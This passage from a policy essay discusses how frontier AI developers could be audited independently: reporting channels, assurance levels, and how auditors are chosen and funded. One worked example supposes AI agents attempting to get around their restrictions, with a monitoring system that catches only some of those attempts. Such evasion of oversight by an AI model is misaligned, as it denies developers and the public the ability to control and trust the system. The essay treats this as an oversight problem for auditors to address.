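| The evaluators' letter | Yes, after a redaction process with a time limit | Dana could go directly to the developer's board |
| OpenAI's principles | Probably, unless the developer calls the figure sensitive | Depends on the contract |
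| White House Accord | Only if the contract allows it | Depends on the contract |
| EU Code of Practice | Only if the contract allows it | Perhaps not, because the developer never put the model on the market |

The last row shows a gap in the European system. A signatory sends the AI Office its report on a model when it puts the model on the market. If it shelves the model instead, there may be no report to attach Dana's to. Requiring evaluators to report serious faults directly to an authority, whether or not the developer releases the model, would close this gap without making trade secrets public.

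### Auditors who see the secrets and publish a conclusion

Another approach, which its proponents call frontier AI auditing, would end negotiations over each piece of evidence. Auditors would see a developer's confidential information, verify the developer's claims about safety and security, and assess its systems and practices against relevant standards. They would then publish their conclusions and a grade for how thorough the audit was.

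The grades, called AI Assurance Levels, run from AAL-1 to AAL-4. AAL-1 is an audit of a system over a limited period. At AAL-4, auditors verify continuously, with methods meant to work even if the developer tries to deceive them. The level describes how far readers can rely on the audit, not how safe the developer is, so a company could get a very bad result from a very thorough audit.

Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring catches 95% of attempts by its agents to get around their restrictions. After an AAL-1 audit, the auditor might report that the records it received support the claim. At a higher assurance level, the auditor would also look for records the developer had left out, and might conclude that the true figure is below 80%. Either way, the public would learn the conclusion and how much confidence it deserves, without seeing how the monitoring works.

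Publishing only a grade suits buyers and regulators, who often need a reliable answer more than they need the evidence. It suits researchers less well, because they want to know why the monitoring fails so that they can prevent the same failure elsewhere. A grade could also give developers an excuse to withhold harmless evidence. Auditors should therefore publish the grade with whatever evidence is safe to release.

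An audit also becomes outdated. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that an AI system that passed an evaluation last month may behave differently today, because updates, settings and chance all affect its answers. An audit conclusion should name the version it applies to and have an expiry date. Continuous verification would reduce the problem, but it would give the auditor permanent access to some of the developer's most valuable secrets.

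### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under most of these arrangements, the developer still chooses the auditor and often pays it. An auditor that gives bad grades may lose its client, and a lenient auditor may be harder to catch if nobody else can see the evidence.

Companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, and investors still find audited accounts useful. But Arthur Andersen, which in 2000 earned more from consulting for the energy company Enron than from auditing it, approved accounts that concealed Enron's true condition. The United States later restricted such consulting and created a public board that inspects the auditors of listed companies and can penalise them. AI auditing has no established equivalent, so the comparison supports relying on private auditors only if someone also checks their work.

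Choosing auditors at random and paying them from a common fund can make them more honest. The economist Esther Duflo and three co-authors tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors often reported that a factory met the legal limit when it did not. In the experiment, auditors were randomly assigned to some factories and received a fixed fee from a central pool. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. The randomly assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

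Copying all of this for AI would be difficult. An inspector can check an auditor's reading by measuring a chimney's smoke again, but two competent evaluators may disagree in good faith about whether a model is deceptive. Gujarat also had many auditors to assign, while only a few organisations can test a frontier model for biological risks. Still, choosing at random among even three qualified evaluators would prevent a developer from always picking the friendliest.

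Pooled funding is easier to introduce. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a shared AI Assessment Fund, because charitable donations are unpredictable and too small to support enough evaluators. An evaluator could then criticise a developer without losing a fee. The fund could also pay for a second opinion when a report seemed too lenient.

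Under the proposal, the Frontier Model Forum would start the fund by bringing together the founding members and providing the first money. That might get the fund running quickly, but the developers should not decide who receives grants, because evaluators would then have reason to please all of them instead of one. It would be better to set each company's contribution by a fixed formula and have the grants awarded by a board that no developer appoints.

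METR's experience suggests that money is the smaller part of the problem. METR takes no payment from developers for its risk assessments, but wanting good relations with them has affected its reports. A fund could replace developers' fees, but evaluators would still depend on developers for access to unreleased models.

Evaluators depend less on developers when a model's weights are public. METR's *Featured Research* lists tests of the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models with "no company involvement", which was possible because anyone can download and run these models. For closed models, a law could give an approved evaluator access even if the developer would prefer a different evaluator. The evaluator would still have to protect trade secrets, but it could publish an unwelcome conclusion without worrying that the developer would refuse it access next time.
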